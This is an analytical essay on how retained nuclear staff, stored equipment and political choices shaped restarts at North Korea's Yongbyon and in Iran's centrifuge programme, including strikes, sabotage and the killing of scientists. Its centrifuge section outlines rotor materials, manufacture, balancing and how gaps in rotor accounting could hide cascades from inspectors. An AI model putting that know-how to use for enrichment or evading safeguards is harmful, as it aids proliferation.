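During the freeze, corrosion damaged the building used for the acid step, called fluorination, so badly that the staff abandoned it. They first tried to rebuild the line in the same place, an attempt the IAEA found quite primitive. Then they installed a different, dry process in another building. The equipment for the steps before and after fluorination was in reasonable working order. Workers at the front of the plant were still making uranium dioxide in July 2007, although the plant could not yet turn much of it into metal.

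Braun and colleagues write that the corrosion delayed the production of new fuel until 2007. Even that date may be too early. In 2008 Hecker described the replacement as a makeshift line with limited capacity, and wrote that it was not yet in full operation when the plant shut down on 15 July 2007. More than four years after the restart began, Yongbyon's fuel production had still not returned to its earlier level, although the same organisation had restarted the reactor in weeks.

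The delay is weak evidence of how fast the staff could have worked, because they had no reason to hurry. In January 2004 they still had one full load of old fuel in storage, and they told Hecker that they were not rushing to make more. They loaded the stored fuel in June 2005. In the restart formula, the fluorination line had several years to spare, so it was not on the longest chain.

Without that stock of old fuel, the 2003 restart would have had to wait for the fluorination line, however well the operators had maintained the reactor. The rods loaded in 2003 and 2005 were all made before the 1994 shutdown. For the 2013 core, North Korea again drew on the old stock, including rods made for the 50-megawatt reactor.

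### Hecker's 2008 estimates, task by task

The disablement of 2007 and 2008 created a new set of repairs. Hecker's two forecasts, 6 to 12 months or 12 to 18 months, depended on what happened to the fuel. He did not publish a breakdown, but his report contains estimates for the main tasks, and the restart formula can combine them. Three chains could run side by side:

*T* = max( cooling, fuel, reprocessing )

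| Task | Most fuel still in the reactor | Reactor emptied, spare rods kept | Reactor emptied, spare rods sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the inside of the cooling tower | up to 12 months | up to 12 months | up to 12 months |
| Prepare replacement fuel | little work | close to 12 months | about 12 months more |
| Repair the entrance to the reprocessing plant | a few months | a few months | a few months |
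| Hecker's total | 6 to 12 months | not given | 12 to 18 months |

In the first case, the fuel chain is short because North Korea had about 1,700 finished rods in store, enough to replace the 1,440 that workers had removed by mid-February 2008. The longest task is therefore rebuilding the cooling tower's wooden interior. Yongbyon's chief engineer said this would take a year, but Hecker thought workers could do it much faster if necessary, so the estimate is 6 to 12 months.

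Once the reactor was empty, preparing fuel would take the longest, because North Korea would have to adapt and clad the rods it had made for the larger reactor. These were about 10% longer than the standard rods, so operators could stack them nine high in each channel instead of ten. If someone had bent the spare rods, recasting them would have added several months.

Hecker estimated that selling the rods would have added about a year, since North Korea would then have had to make new uranium metal. With the year he allowed for adapting old rods, the total is two years, which exceeds his upper limit of 18 months. He may have assumed that much of the work could overlap. His limit still looks optimistic, because making new metal would have depended on the makeshift fluorination line, which had never run at full capacity.

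Adding skilled operators would have made little difference to any of these figures unless they could also machine rods or rebuild the cooling tower.

### Why the reactor stayed idle until 2013

The reactor then fared worse than in any of these cases. In June 2008 North Korea blew up the entire cooling tower as a gesture of goodwill. Workers finished unloading the fuel, but North Korea kept its spare rods. In April 2009 it withdrew from the agreement, expelled the inspectors again and announced it would resume normal operations at Yongbyon.

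The reprocessing plant's restart matched Hecker's forecast. Its staff reversed the disablement within months, and in early November 2009 North Korea announced that they had finished reprocessing the fuel. The reactor had still not restarted when Hecker visited in November 2010, and the chief engineer told him it was on stand-by. Hecker replied that many people in the West thought it could no longer run, and the engineer pointed out that people had said the same in 2003. Satellite images first showed signs of operation in August 2013, more than four years after North Korea announced that it would restart its nuclear facilities.

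Braun and colleagues do not claim to know the reason, but suggest the reactor lacked adequate cooling. The old system had recirculated its water through the cooling tower. Without the tower, the reactor needed a much larger flow of river water, which would pass through once and return to the river. North Korea was building a pump house for a new reactor next door, and its pipes ran past the site of the old tower. Engineers appear to have tested the flow in June 2013, two months before the old reactor restarted, which fits this explanation well.

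A lack of cooling does not fully explain the four-year gap, though. The chief engineer had wanted one year to rebuild the tower's interior. Replacing the whole tower would have taken longer, but North Korea had built the original and did not try to build another. It also converted the building where it had made fuel rods into a centrifuge plant. Hecker (2010) took these decisions to confirm that North Korea had been prepared to give up plutonium production. On this reading, the leadership lost interest in the reactor for several years and then changed its mind. North Korea announced a restart in April 2013, and the reactor was running four months later.

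The restart time is therefore either about 52 months or about four, depending on which announcement counts as the decision. The shorter figure leaves out earlier preparation, including most of the work on the pump house. Neither figure is evidence of a shortage of operators.

The reactor also did not quickly regain its earlier output. It ran intermittently and at low power, and by the end of 2015 its fuel probably contained less than 6 kilograms of plutonium, compared with the about 14 kilograms it would have made since August 2013 under ideal conditions. Sand sometimes filled the water intakes. Engineers built an earth dam across the river in March 2014 to secure the water supply, but heavy rain breached it later that year. Some experienced staff had moved to the new reactor, so a weaker crew could have contributed to the poor output, but the water problems are much better documented.

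A later shutdown followed a similar course. The reactor stopped in December 2018 and showed signs of operation again from July 2021. In *What the Restarting of North Korea's Yongbyon Reactor Means*, Panda (2021) argues that the political conditions for a restart were in place by mid-2019, after the failed summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in Hanoi. He attributes the two-year delay that followed to floods in 2019 and 2020 and to the pandemic, and does not mention staff.

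### A new reactor and a new centrifuge hall

Hecker's 2010 visit also lets us compare two new projects at Yongbyon, one in a field where North Korea had little experience and one in a field where it turned out to have a lot.

The first was an experimental light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Construction began in July 2010. The man in charge, Chief Engineer Yu, had been chief engineer of the small gas-cooled reactor. He told Hecker that a new, young team with no experience of reactor design had designed the light-water reactor, and that the designers of the older reactors would mentor them. The team had not yet brought in any of the North Koreans who had worked on the light-water reactors promised under the Agreed Framework.

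Yu aimed to start the reactor in 2012. By the end of 2015 it looked complete from outside but had not run. The IAEA first reported signs of start-up, a discharge of warm cooling water, in December 2023, more than 13 years after construction began.

Inexperience is one of several possible reasons for the delay. Braun and colleagues also list problems with control systems, fuel, cladding and cooling water. A shortage of enriched uranium probably did not cause the delay, because the new centrifuges, if they worked as North Korea said, could have produced enough for up to two and a half loads of fuel by the end of 2015. But turning this uranium into fuel was new to Yongbyon. The reactor needed ceramic pellets instead of metal rods, and in 2010 Yu's team had not decided which metal should enclose them. The veterans had no experience of this work, so they could not teach it. Skills gained on one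 type of reactor may help little with another, even when the same people are available to pass them on.

At the centrifuge hall, by contrast, Hecker looked down from a modern control room on about 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. His guides said they were running, and what he saw was consistent with that, but he could not confirm it. IAEA inspectors had access to the building until April 2009, when it was still part of the fuel plant. North Korea had therefore gutted it, renovated it and installed the centrifuges in about 19 months.

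Making the centrifuges would have taken up most of that time. Braun reports that North Korea had two imported machines for forming rotors, which could together make 1,500 a year, so 2,000 rotors would take 16 months. That leaves no time to design a centrifuge, make it work reliably and learn how to run hundreds together. Braun and colleagues conclude that North Korea had run an active centrifuge programme for probably more than a decade. They think it must have had a pilot plant elsewhere, with at least two cascades, or 660 centrifuges.

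So North Korea had a second experienced workforce that outsiders had not seen. It probably included designers, machinists and cascade operators, and at least some of them had kept working during the Agreed Framework, which froze only the plutonium facilities. Part of their skill came from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who supplied a starter kit of centrifuges and trained North Korean specialists at his laboratory. His own specialists also visited North Korea. Hecker thinks this hands-on coaching helped North Korea master centrifuges relatively quickly. In January 2004, however, Vice Minister Kim Gye Gwan had told Hecker's group that the country had no enrichment programme, and no equipment or technical expertise for one.

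The hall is good evidence that experienced people can build quickly, but it is not an example of a restart, because this team had probably never stopped. Besides skill, the team needed materials and components. Hecker did not believe that North Korea could make many of the key ones itself, such as the special steel for the rotors, and he thought this limited how far it could expand. The contrast with the light-water reactor fits the view that experience matters, but it cannot show how much, because a reactor is a larger and more varied job than a cascade, which repeats one machine hundreds of times.

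North Korea has kept expanding its enrichment capacity. It doubled the size of the building in 2013 and 2014. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency had identified an additional enrichment plant at Yongbyon (CNA, *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion*, 2026). Two months later he described another extension to the original plant, which had been under construction since mid-September and was complete on the outside by late October (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources. It can therefore tell within weeks when a building went up, but not how many centrifuges are inside or who is installing them.

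### Did North Korea keep its people?

Premise 2 is that North Korea kept the people with the necessary skills, and the evidence for this is good in the case of senior staff. Ri had retired as director by February 2008 but then became a counsellor to the department that oversees nuclear work, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). He was still answering Hecker's questions that month. Yu moved from the old reactor to the new one. The head of the safeguards section whom Hecker met in 2004 was apparently still a section head at Yongbyon in 2010.

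The designers of the light-water reactor were in their forties in 2010 and had spent their careers at Yongbyon, so many of them must have been there during the freeze. The site had therefore kept younger engineers as well as the programme's founders.

Much less is known about everyone else. Hecker met directors and chief engineers, and no one has published staff lists or figures on turnover. The evidence that technicians, welders and machinists stayed is indirect. North Korea maintained the reactor for eight years and staffed the reprocessing plant around the clock a few weeks after the inspectors left, and it is hard to see how it could have recruited and trained a new crew in those weeks. Premise 2 is therefore probably true for the plutonium facilities. The hall makes it very likely for the centrifuge programme too, although nobody outside the country knows who its staff were.

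### What set the pace

Premise 3, that skilled staff affected the speed of restarts more than stored equipment or material did, does not hold for Yongbyon as a whole. The maintained facilities that had fuel restarted within weeks. Elsewhere, the schedule depended on corrosion, missing suppliers, the lack of a cooling system or the wishes of the leadership. Retained staff seem to explain the fast restart in 2003, but they also had an intact reactor, a full load of fresh fuel and 50 tonnes of spent fuel in a pool.

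Yongbyon's staff were available for every restart, so their availability cannot explain why some restarts went faster than others, even if every restart depended on them. The maintenance that kept the small reactor usable was also skilled work, so part of the apparent benefit of stored equipment came from the people who had looked after it.

Staff probably mattered most where the equipment was sound but the work still required judgement, as in protecting old fuel or improving the reprocessing line. No one at Yongbyon tried to restart a facility without experienced people, so premise 4, that removing them would have slowed the work, remains untested.

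Hecker's advice in 2008 reflected the physical limits. He wanted negotiators to give the highest priority to emptying the reactor and disabling or buying the spare fuel rods, and then move on to dismantlement. He also brought up new work for Yongbyon's staff, but North Korean officials told him this could wait until the facilities were gone.

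## Iran: centrifuge makers and researchers kept at work under the 2015 deal

Iran's centrifuge engineers kept working under the 2015 deal (the JCPOA), which specified which machines they could run, test and make. The engineers behind North Korea's centrifuge hall had probably kept working too, but outsiders did not know about them. When the United States left the JCPOA in May 2018, Iran had operators running cascades every day, researchers testing newer designs, and thousands of machines in storage. Either the people or the machines could explain why enrichment expanded quickly from 2019. The later attacks on Iran help to separate these explanations, because they destroyed buildings and equipment while most of the technicians presumably survived.

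### What the deal left running

Before the deal Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, nearly all of them IR-1s, an old and inefficient model. About 9,900 of the IR-1s were enriching uranium. *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), let Iran keep up to 5,060 IR-1s enriching for ten years at Natanz, its main enrichment site. The operators there kept practising their whole job, including replacing failed machines.

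The people who made IR-1s had much less to do. Iran had to replace failed machines from its stock of spares and could make new ones only if that stock fell to 500. It had about 12,000 spares, so that point was many years away.

Researchers could test four advanced centrifuge models with uranium, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, and three more without it. Iran could run up to ten IR-4s together but only a single IR-5, and it could not test 30 IR-6s together until eight and a half years into the deal. Welded pipes mixed the enriched and depleted gas back together, so the researchers gained data but Iran kept no enriched uranium from the tests. Computer modelling of new designs could continue, including at universities, but a prototype needed approval from the Joint Commission, which supervised the deal.

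The deal allowed Iran to start factory production of advanced centrifuges at the end of year eight, in January 2024. It could then make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year without rotors, the spinning tubes at their core. After year ten, it could make complete machines.

Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, had to stop enriching for 15 years but kept 1,044 IR-1s. Two of its six cascades were to make stable isotopes with Russian help. The other four were in effect frozen, staying in place with nearly all their equipment. Iran moved most of its surplus machines, including all its installed IR-2ms, to a hall at Natanz next to the working cascades, where the IAEA monitored them. It stored the pipes, valves and electrical drives there too. The deal required steps that were harder to undo in only a few places. One was the Natanz pilot plant, where Iran had to take the rotors out of one cascade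 and inject epoxy resin into its pipes.

The deal therefore preserved the skills of operators and researchers better than those of production workers, who had few machines to make.

### How a centrifuge is made

A rotor is a thin-walled tube that spins in a vacuum inside a casing. The spin presses the heavier uranium-238 slightly more towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. A faster rotor separates more, but it also has to hold itself together. The stress in a thin spinning ring is its density times the square of its wall speed, so the top speed is

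*v* = √( *σ* / *ρ* )

where *σ* is the strength of the material and *ρ* its density. A strong aluminium alloy (450 megapascals, 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre) gives about 400 metres a second, and maraging steel, a very strong alloy, gives about 500. Carbon fibre composites can reach 700 or more. The IR-1 has an aluminium rotor, and Iran's main advanced models use carbon fibre.

To make a metal tube, workers use a flow-forming machine, whose rollers press a metal blank over a steel core called a mandrel. For a carbon-fibre tube, a filament-winding machine wraps resin-soaked fibre around a mandrel, and an oven hardens the resin. A team has to find the right tension, winding angle and heating schedule by trial and error, but can then write them down or program them into the machine.

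Longer rotors separate more, but they bend, and at certain speeds the bending resonates and can destroy the machine. Many designs therefore join short tubes with bellows, thin flexible rings that let the rotor pass through those speeds. Bellows are hard to make because they must flex without losing strength. The rotor stands on a fine needle in an oil-filled cup, and magnets hold its top without touching it.

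Next, technicians balance the rotor by spinning it, measuring the vibration and correcting tiny differences in weight. An IR-1 rotor has a radius of about 5 centimetres. At 60,000 revolutions a minute, a milligram of dirt on its wall pulls outwards with a force equal to the weight of about 200 grams, and the direction of the pull turns full circle a thousand times a second. This is why sweat from bare hands wrecked some of Iran's early machines. An instrument can measure an imbalance, but someone has to work out whether it comes from the tube, the bellows, the bearing or the assembly.

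Finally, operators connect the machines into a cascade, test it for leaks and run it first empty and then with gas. They learn to isolate a failing machine before it damages its neighbours. The JCPOA let researchers move from single machines to small and then intermediate cascades "in a logical sequence", because each stage reveals faults that the previous one cannot.

No published study measures how much each step depends on practised staff. Winding and balancing rely heavily on equipment that stores its settings, so experience probably matters most in diagnosing faults and in running a new model in large numbers for the first time. Under the deal, Iran's researchers had practised diagnosing faults but had little chance to run new models in large numbers.

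### The expansion from 2018 to 2021

In July 2018, two months after the US withdrawal, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced a factory that could make rotors for up to 60 centrifuges a day. He said Iran had built it during the negotiations and left it idle, so it could open quickly. No outsider confirmed the claimed capacity.

IAEA reports record the main steps that followed.

| Date | Step | Machines used |
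|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Enrichment passes the 3.67% limit and reaches about 4.5% | IR-1s already running |
| September 2019 | Iran starts keeping the uranium enriched by advanced machines | Small test cascades, later joined by stored IR-2ms and IR-4s |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow | IR-1s left in place |
| November 2020 | First advanced cascade starts in the underground hall at Natanz | 174 IR-2ms |
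| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% at Fordow | 1,044 IR-1s |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% at the Natanz pilot plant | 164 IR-4s and 164 IR-6s |
| December 2021 | First IR-6 cascade starts at Fordow | 166 IR-6s |

These dates are weak evidence of how fast the engineers could work, because politicians chose the timing. From May 2019 to January 2020, Iran announced a new breach about every 60 days to press European governments for economic relief. The move to 20% enrichment followed a law that parliament passed in December 2020, days after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

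The time between an announcement and the start of operation is a better measure. President Hassan Rouhani announced the return to Fordow on 5 November 2019, and operators were feeding gas into the cascades on 9 November. Iran announced enrichment to 60% on 13 April 2021 and had begun by 17 April, although it had never gone above 20% before. Both steps took about four days. Only an experienced crew could have rearranged the cascades that quickly, and it could do so only because the machines were already installed.

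### Stored machines and new ones

Comparing the centrifuges Iran had before the deal with those in its full-size cascades at the end of 2021 shows how much of the expansion required new production. The figures are rounded from IAEA counts.

| Model | In Iran before the deal | In full cascades, end of 2021 | New machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 18,000 | about 6,000 | none |
| IR-2m | about 1,170 | about 1,040 | none |
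| IR-4 | about 160 | about 510 | about 350 |
| IR-6 | a handful | about 330 | about 330 |

Outside experts commonly estimate that an IR-2m has at least four times the enrichment capacity of an IR-1. The 6,000 IR-1s and 1,040 IR-2ms were equivalent to about 10,200 IR-1s, slightly more than the 9,900 that were enriching before the deal. Iran had regained its earlier output within about two and a half years of its first breach, and the machines it had owned in 2015 were enough to do so.

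People still had to reinstall those machines, and most of the IR-2ms had never enriched uranium, so the operators had something to learn. But the deal had kept the machines, the halls and the staff, and the machines alone account for the recovered capacity. If Iran had destroyed its IR-2ms in 2016, it would have needed to make about a thousand machines to reach the same capacity. From September 2019 to the end of 2021, it made about 680 IR-4s and IR-6s for these cascades, or about 25 a month. At that rate, replacing the IR-2ms would have taken more than three years.

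Evidence of the production workforce is clearer after 2021. By June 2025 Iran had nearly 22,000 centrifuges at its enrichment sites, according to a count by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The full cascades of 2021 had held about 8,000. Some of the increase came from stored IR-1s, but most came from advanced models that Iran had to make. If Iran made 10,000 new machines in three and a half years, a cautious estimate, it averaged about eight a day.

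Stored centrifuges cannot explain that growth. It required people who could make rotors in large numbers, as well as machine tools and a steady supply of carbon fibre. The IAEA could not watch the work for most of that period, so it is not known how much of the rise from 25 a month to about 240 came from better skill, how much from extra equipment and how much from orders to build more.

### Sabotage at Natanz and Karaj

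In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the centrifuge assembly centre at Natanz. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso attribute it to Israeli sabotage in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Salehi announced that Iran would build a larger hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", according to CSIS. Construction began later that year at the site Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. The hall was still not operational in July 2026, according to an Institute assessment reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*.

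Iran built most of its advanced centrifuges while the new hall was still under construction. The pilot plant had a full IR-6 cascade by April 2021, nine months after the explosion. Assemblers need clean rooms, balancing equipment and power, but Iran's evidently managed without the new hall.

A second attack on Natanz, on 11 April 2021, cut power to the underground hall and damaged a large number of IR-1s. Iran had thousands of spares, which limited the loss, and was running about 30 IR-1 cascades there again by late 2021. Experienced crews must also have sped up the replacement.

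The closest test of the workforce that made parts came in June 2021, when a drone hit a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, that produced centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. Diplomats told the Wall Street Journal that limited production restarted in late August and that by November the workshop had made key parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. In January 2022 the IAEA reported that Iran had moved the work to Esfahan, and in April it confirmed another move, to Natanz. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran later repaired the Karaj workshop, which went back to making non-rotating parts.

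Two months is a short interruption for such a specialised product. A team without experience could hardly have restarted the line so quickly and then moved it twice within months. But the strike had not destroyed all the forming and winding machines, so skilled people were again working with surviving equipment. The case does show that the building did not determine how quickly production could resume.

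### The argument that knowledge could not be reversed

In April 2021 governments began talks in Vienna on restoring the deal. Iran could ship out uranium and put centrifuges back into storage, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running advanced models. Britain, France and Germany warned of irreversible gains in knowledge. In May the IAEA's Rafael Grossi told the Financial Times that this knowledge meant a simple return to the 2015 terms was no longer possible. In September Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said that a strict return to compliance would soon no longer restore the deal's original benefits. By early 2022 US officials had concluded that even a restored deal would leave Iran less than a year from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

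The argument is strongest for facts about designs. Once researchers know which centrifuge model survives months of operation and which bellows crack, they can record it, and inspectors cannot remove that knowledge. Production skill is easier to lose, because some of it would fade if a new deal stopped manufacture for ten years.

The original deal had already allowed for much of this learning. Iran could test the IR-6 from the start and could make complete IR-6s after year ten, in January 2026. So part of what diplomats called irreversible was knowledge that Iran had gained about five years ahead of schedule. The breaches also exceeded the schedule in scale, because the deal never allowed Iran to run full cascades of advanced machines and keep the enriched uranium during those years.

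Experience can shorten a restart by reducing the time needed to replace destroyed machines. Suppose a new agreement had required Iran to scrap its advanced centrifuges, and Iran later wanted six cascades of 170, or 1,020 machines. Building them would have taken about 41 months at the 2019–2021 rate of about 25 a month, but a little over four months at eight a day. If even half of that difference came from experience, dismantling the machines would have delayed a restart by much less in 2025 than in 2019. The four-month estimate holds only if the factories and their tools survive the agreement. Negotiators could still have limited the winding and forming machines, even though they could not remove the knowledge.

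### Counting rotors without cameras

The JCPOA's authors had not tried to monitor skill. They monitored the parts that skilled people make. For 20 years, under the EEAS text, Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows and let inspectors count and number them. It also had to declare its flow-forming machines, filament-winding machines and mandrels and accept continuous surveillance of them. Since no centrifuge works without a rotor, the inspectors could check for hidden machines by simple accounting:

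hidden machines = rotors made − machines installed − machines broken − rotors in stock

Here, the tubes of one machine count as one rotor. Inspectors can see the installed machines and the declared stock, but they need cameras to know how many rotors a workshop has made and records of failures to know how many have broken.

Iran stopped applying the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. Cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran withheld the footage. The strike on Karaj then destroyed one of the four cameras there and damaged another, and Iran removed them all. The Jerusalem Post reported Grossi as saying in November 2021 that the lack of access to the workshop was seriously affecting the agency's ability to restore "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what Iran had made. The agency installed new cameras at the later sites, but Iran took down the JCPOA cameras in June 2022.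 The IAEA has since said that it has lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

A small uncertainty in this calculation can hide enough centrifuges for a useful plant. If a factory makes 3,000 rotors in an unmonitored year and inspectors can account for 2,500, the other 500 are enough for three cascades. Those rotors may have broken in testing, but inspectors who return later cannot easily find out, because broken rotors leave little evidence unless someone keeps them.

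Skilled centrifuge makers are therefore a problem for verification even if nobody is cheating. A state whose workers can make eight centrifuges a day can fill a small hidden plant in two months. Its workshops don't need a building the size of a reactor, and they give off little that a satellite can detect. In North Korea, a practised team had already installed 2,000 centrifuges in a converted fuel plant before outsiders saw them.

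### Plants destroyed, technicians alive

In 2019 Iran had both machines and staff. It lost nearly all its known centrifuges, and the plants that made them, to strikes in the 12-day war of June 2025. Israel also killed some scientists, but there is no sign that it killed most of the thousands of operators, machinists and technicians.

Early estimates of the damage differed widely. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes a leaked, low-confidence assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had set Iran back by months and left some centrifuges intact. Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *Some of Iran’s enriched uranium survived attacks, Israeli official says* (2025) reported growing agreement that the strikes had damaged or destroyed all of the roughly 18,000 working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, probably beyond repair. The Institute's figure of nearly 22,000 may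 be higher because it includes machines that were installed but not running. Israeli officials quoted in Axios' *Israeli officials see "significant" damage to Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025) said the strikes had also destroyed several centrifuge production lines. The officials had an interest in presenting the campaign as a success, but later satellite images support this claim.

Albright and colleagues went through those images site by site in November 2025, five months after the war. They concluded that Iran did not appear able to enrich uranium in any significant way or to make centrifuges in significant numbers. In the restart formula's terms, they found several chains of tasks, each missing equipment.

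| What a restart needs | Condition in November 2025 | What could shorten the work |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | Conversion plant at Esfahan destroyed, no clean-up | Using gas enriched before the war, if Iran can reach it |
| Rotors and other parts | Karaj destroyed, no clean-up | Surviving machine tools or hidden workshops |
| Complete centrifuges | Almost all known machines lost | Machines built before the war but never installed |
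| A hall with power and cooling | Natanz without electricity, Fordow's ventilation shafts destroyed and its entrances blocked | Finishing a tunnel site |

Staff experience would help with every row of the table, but it cannot replace the conversion plant, which depended on imported equipment now under sanctions. Iran may not need that plant at first, because it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the war, and the IAEA believes much of it is in tunnels at Esfahan. Like North Korea's stock of old fuel rods, this material could let Iran skip the slowest step of a restart.

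In late summer 2025, Iranian workers spread at least 19 chillers (cooling units) around the Natanz site, apparently so that one strike could not destroy them all. Albright and colleagues note that chillers are hard to replace and that a running plant would have needed them. This suggests the staff were protecting scarce hardware and not yet preparing to use it.

Another suspected centrifuge workshop is in a part of the Esfahan complex that Israel may have identified as a manufacturing site. The building was still in ruins in January 2026, although someone had cleared a path through the middle, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026).

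Then the war that began on 28 February 2026 interrupted whatever recovery was under way. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that strikes hit nuclear facilities again. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute found that the strikes focused on places linked to weaponization and did little new damage to the enrichment sites, which were already in ruins. Another Jerusalem Post report says that both wars badly damaged Iran's ability to build centrifuges and describes the nuclear programme as in hibernation, at least for now. Both accounts can be true if the new damage fell on workshops rather than enrichment halls.

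### What has resumed since

No public evidence shows that Iran has resumed enrichment or large-scale centrifuge production. The most visible work is at Pickaxe Mountain, where Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction in 2026 than in any earlier period. FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) treats the work as a breach of a memorandum between the two countries. FDD is an advocacy group that favours a hard line on Iran, but the construction is not in dispute. Digging and reinforcing tunnels requires civil engineers, so the construction gives little indication of whether centrifuge makers are back at work.

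Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025 (Norman, Peled and Ward, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*, 2026). If so, Iran may have had many centrifuges that it had never installed, and the IAEA could no longer calculate how many. Asharq Al-Awsat points out that Iran might only be sheltering them from further bombing. In September 2026 Grossi said that satellite images showed movement around the site but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside (Ynet, *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site*, 2026).

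Nobody outside Iran can settle the matter while inspectors are still shut out. On 19 November 2026, Western governments again pressed Iran to readmit them (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Reuters reports that the IAEA does not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. A small centrifuge cascade running underground would not be distinguishable from an empty tunnel in satellite images.

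### Lost equipment, fear or choice

After the strike on Karaj, Iran was making rotors again within about two months, but seventeen months after the June 2025 strikes, no comparable recovery is visible. Retaining technicians is therefore not enough for a fast restart. The comparison does not show how long the loss of equipment alone would have delayed them, because other things changed too.

One is the threat of another attack. An Israeli official warned in July 2025 that an attempt to use what had survived would invite renewed bombing, and in July 2026 President Trump named Pickaxe Mountain as a possible target. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso describe the resulting dilemma in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. Iran can gather its remaining assets at a closely watched site, exposing them to attack while it digs them out and moves them, or it can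 slowly build new capacity, checking every part it gets from abroad or from civilian firms for defects and sabotage. Experienced engineers could do those checks better than newcomers, but the checks would still be needed.

Iran's clean-up of bombed sites suggests that choice or fear mattered too. By November 2025 it had cleared rubble at three or more sites linked to weaponization, where it appeared to be salvaging equipment or perhaps removing evidence. It had cleared nothing at Karaj. Clearing rubble doesn't require centrifuge specialists or spare parts, so a shortage of either can't explain why Karaj lay untouched. Iran had either decided to leave it alone for the time being or moved the work elsewhere.

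The second possibility is hard to judge because surveillance deters Iran from rebuilding in the open, so outsiders mostly see the places where it is not rebuilding. If a workshop is making rotors in an unmarked building, anyone judging by the visible sites will underestimate how quickly the staff have recovered.

The loss of equipment is the best documented of these explanations, and it would have long delayed even a government that was determined to restart and did not fear attack. The rest of the delay could reflect any mix of caution, political choice and concealment. Iran's record gives mixed support to premise 3, that skilled staff set the pace more than equipment or material did. Stored machines can account for the capacity Iran recovered by 2021, and the loss of machines can account for much of the lack of visible activity since 2025. Between those dates, when Iran had tools, materials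 and a government that wanted more centrifuges, its experienced workforce built them faster than ever before.

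## What killing nuclear scientists did to Iran's programme

The strikes on Iran's enrichment plants destroyed machines but left most of the technicians alive. A separate campaign killed individual scientists. That campaign is a better test than anything at Yongbyon of premise 4, that removing skilled people would have slowed the restart. It is still a poor test, because most of the dead whose work is known had helped to design a weapon, while the quick resumption of 2019 to 2021 depended on people who made and ran centrifuges.

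### Who died and who was responsible

In January 2010 a remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physics professor at Tehran University. That November, attackers on motorbikes fixed explosives to the cars of two nuclear scientists from Shahid Beheshti University. Majid Shahriari died and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived, as Dacey reported in *Fear rises among Iranian physicists* (2010). Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, was shot dead in 2011, and a car bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at the Natanz enrichment plant, in 2012.

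Iran blamed Israel and the United States. Washington called the accusation over Alimohammadi's death "absurd", according to Physics World's *Fear grips Iranian academics*. Many analysts attribute all these attacks to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, but Israel claimed none of them. Warrior Maven, a defence website, describes a young man saying on Iranian television that Mossad had trained him and paid him $120,000, but a prisoner's televised confession is weak evidence.

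Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in an ambush east of Tehran on 27 November 2020, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun. He had run the Amad Plan, a secret weapons project that Iran scaled down in 2003, and then SPND, the defence research organisation that succeeded it. Iran says it has never sought a nuclear weapon. According to *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist* (Krzyzaniak, 2020), Iran's foreign minister wrote on the day of the attack that there were serious indications of an Israeli role. Israel did not claim this killing either.

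Counts of the scientists killed before 2025 differ. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* gives six. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, an article by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, gives ten since 2007. Some of the difference may come from doubtful cases, such as that of Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died in unexplained circumstances in 2007.

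In June 2025 Israel openly killed Iranian nuclear scientists and gave its reasons. Nine died in the opening attack on the night of 12–13 June and a tenth soon afterwards, according to The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia* (2025). Israel struck them in their homes at the same time so that nobody could warn the others. Another scientist, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, survived a strike that killed his 17-year-old son, but a second strike killed him shortly before the ceasefire.

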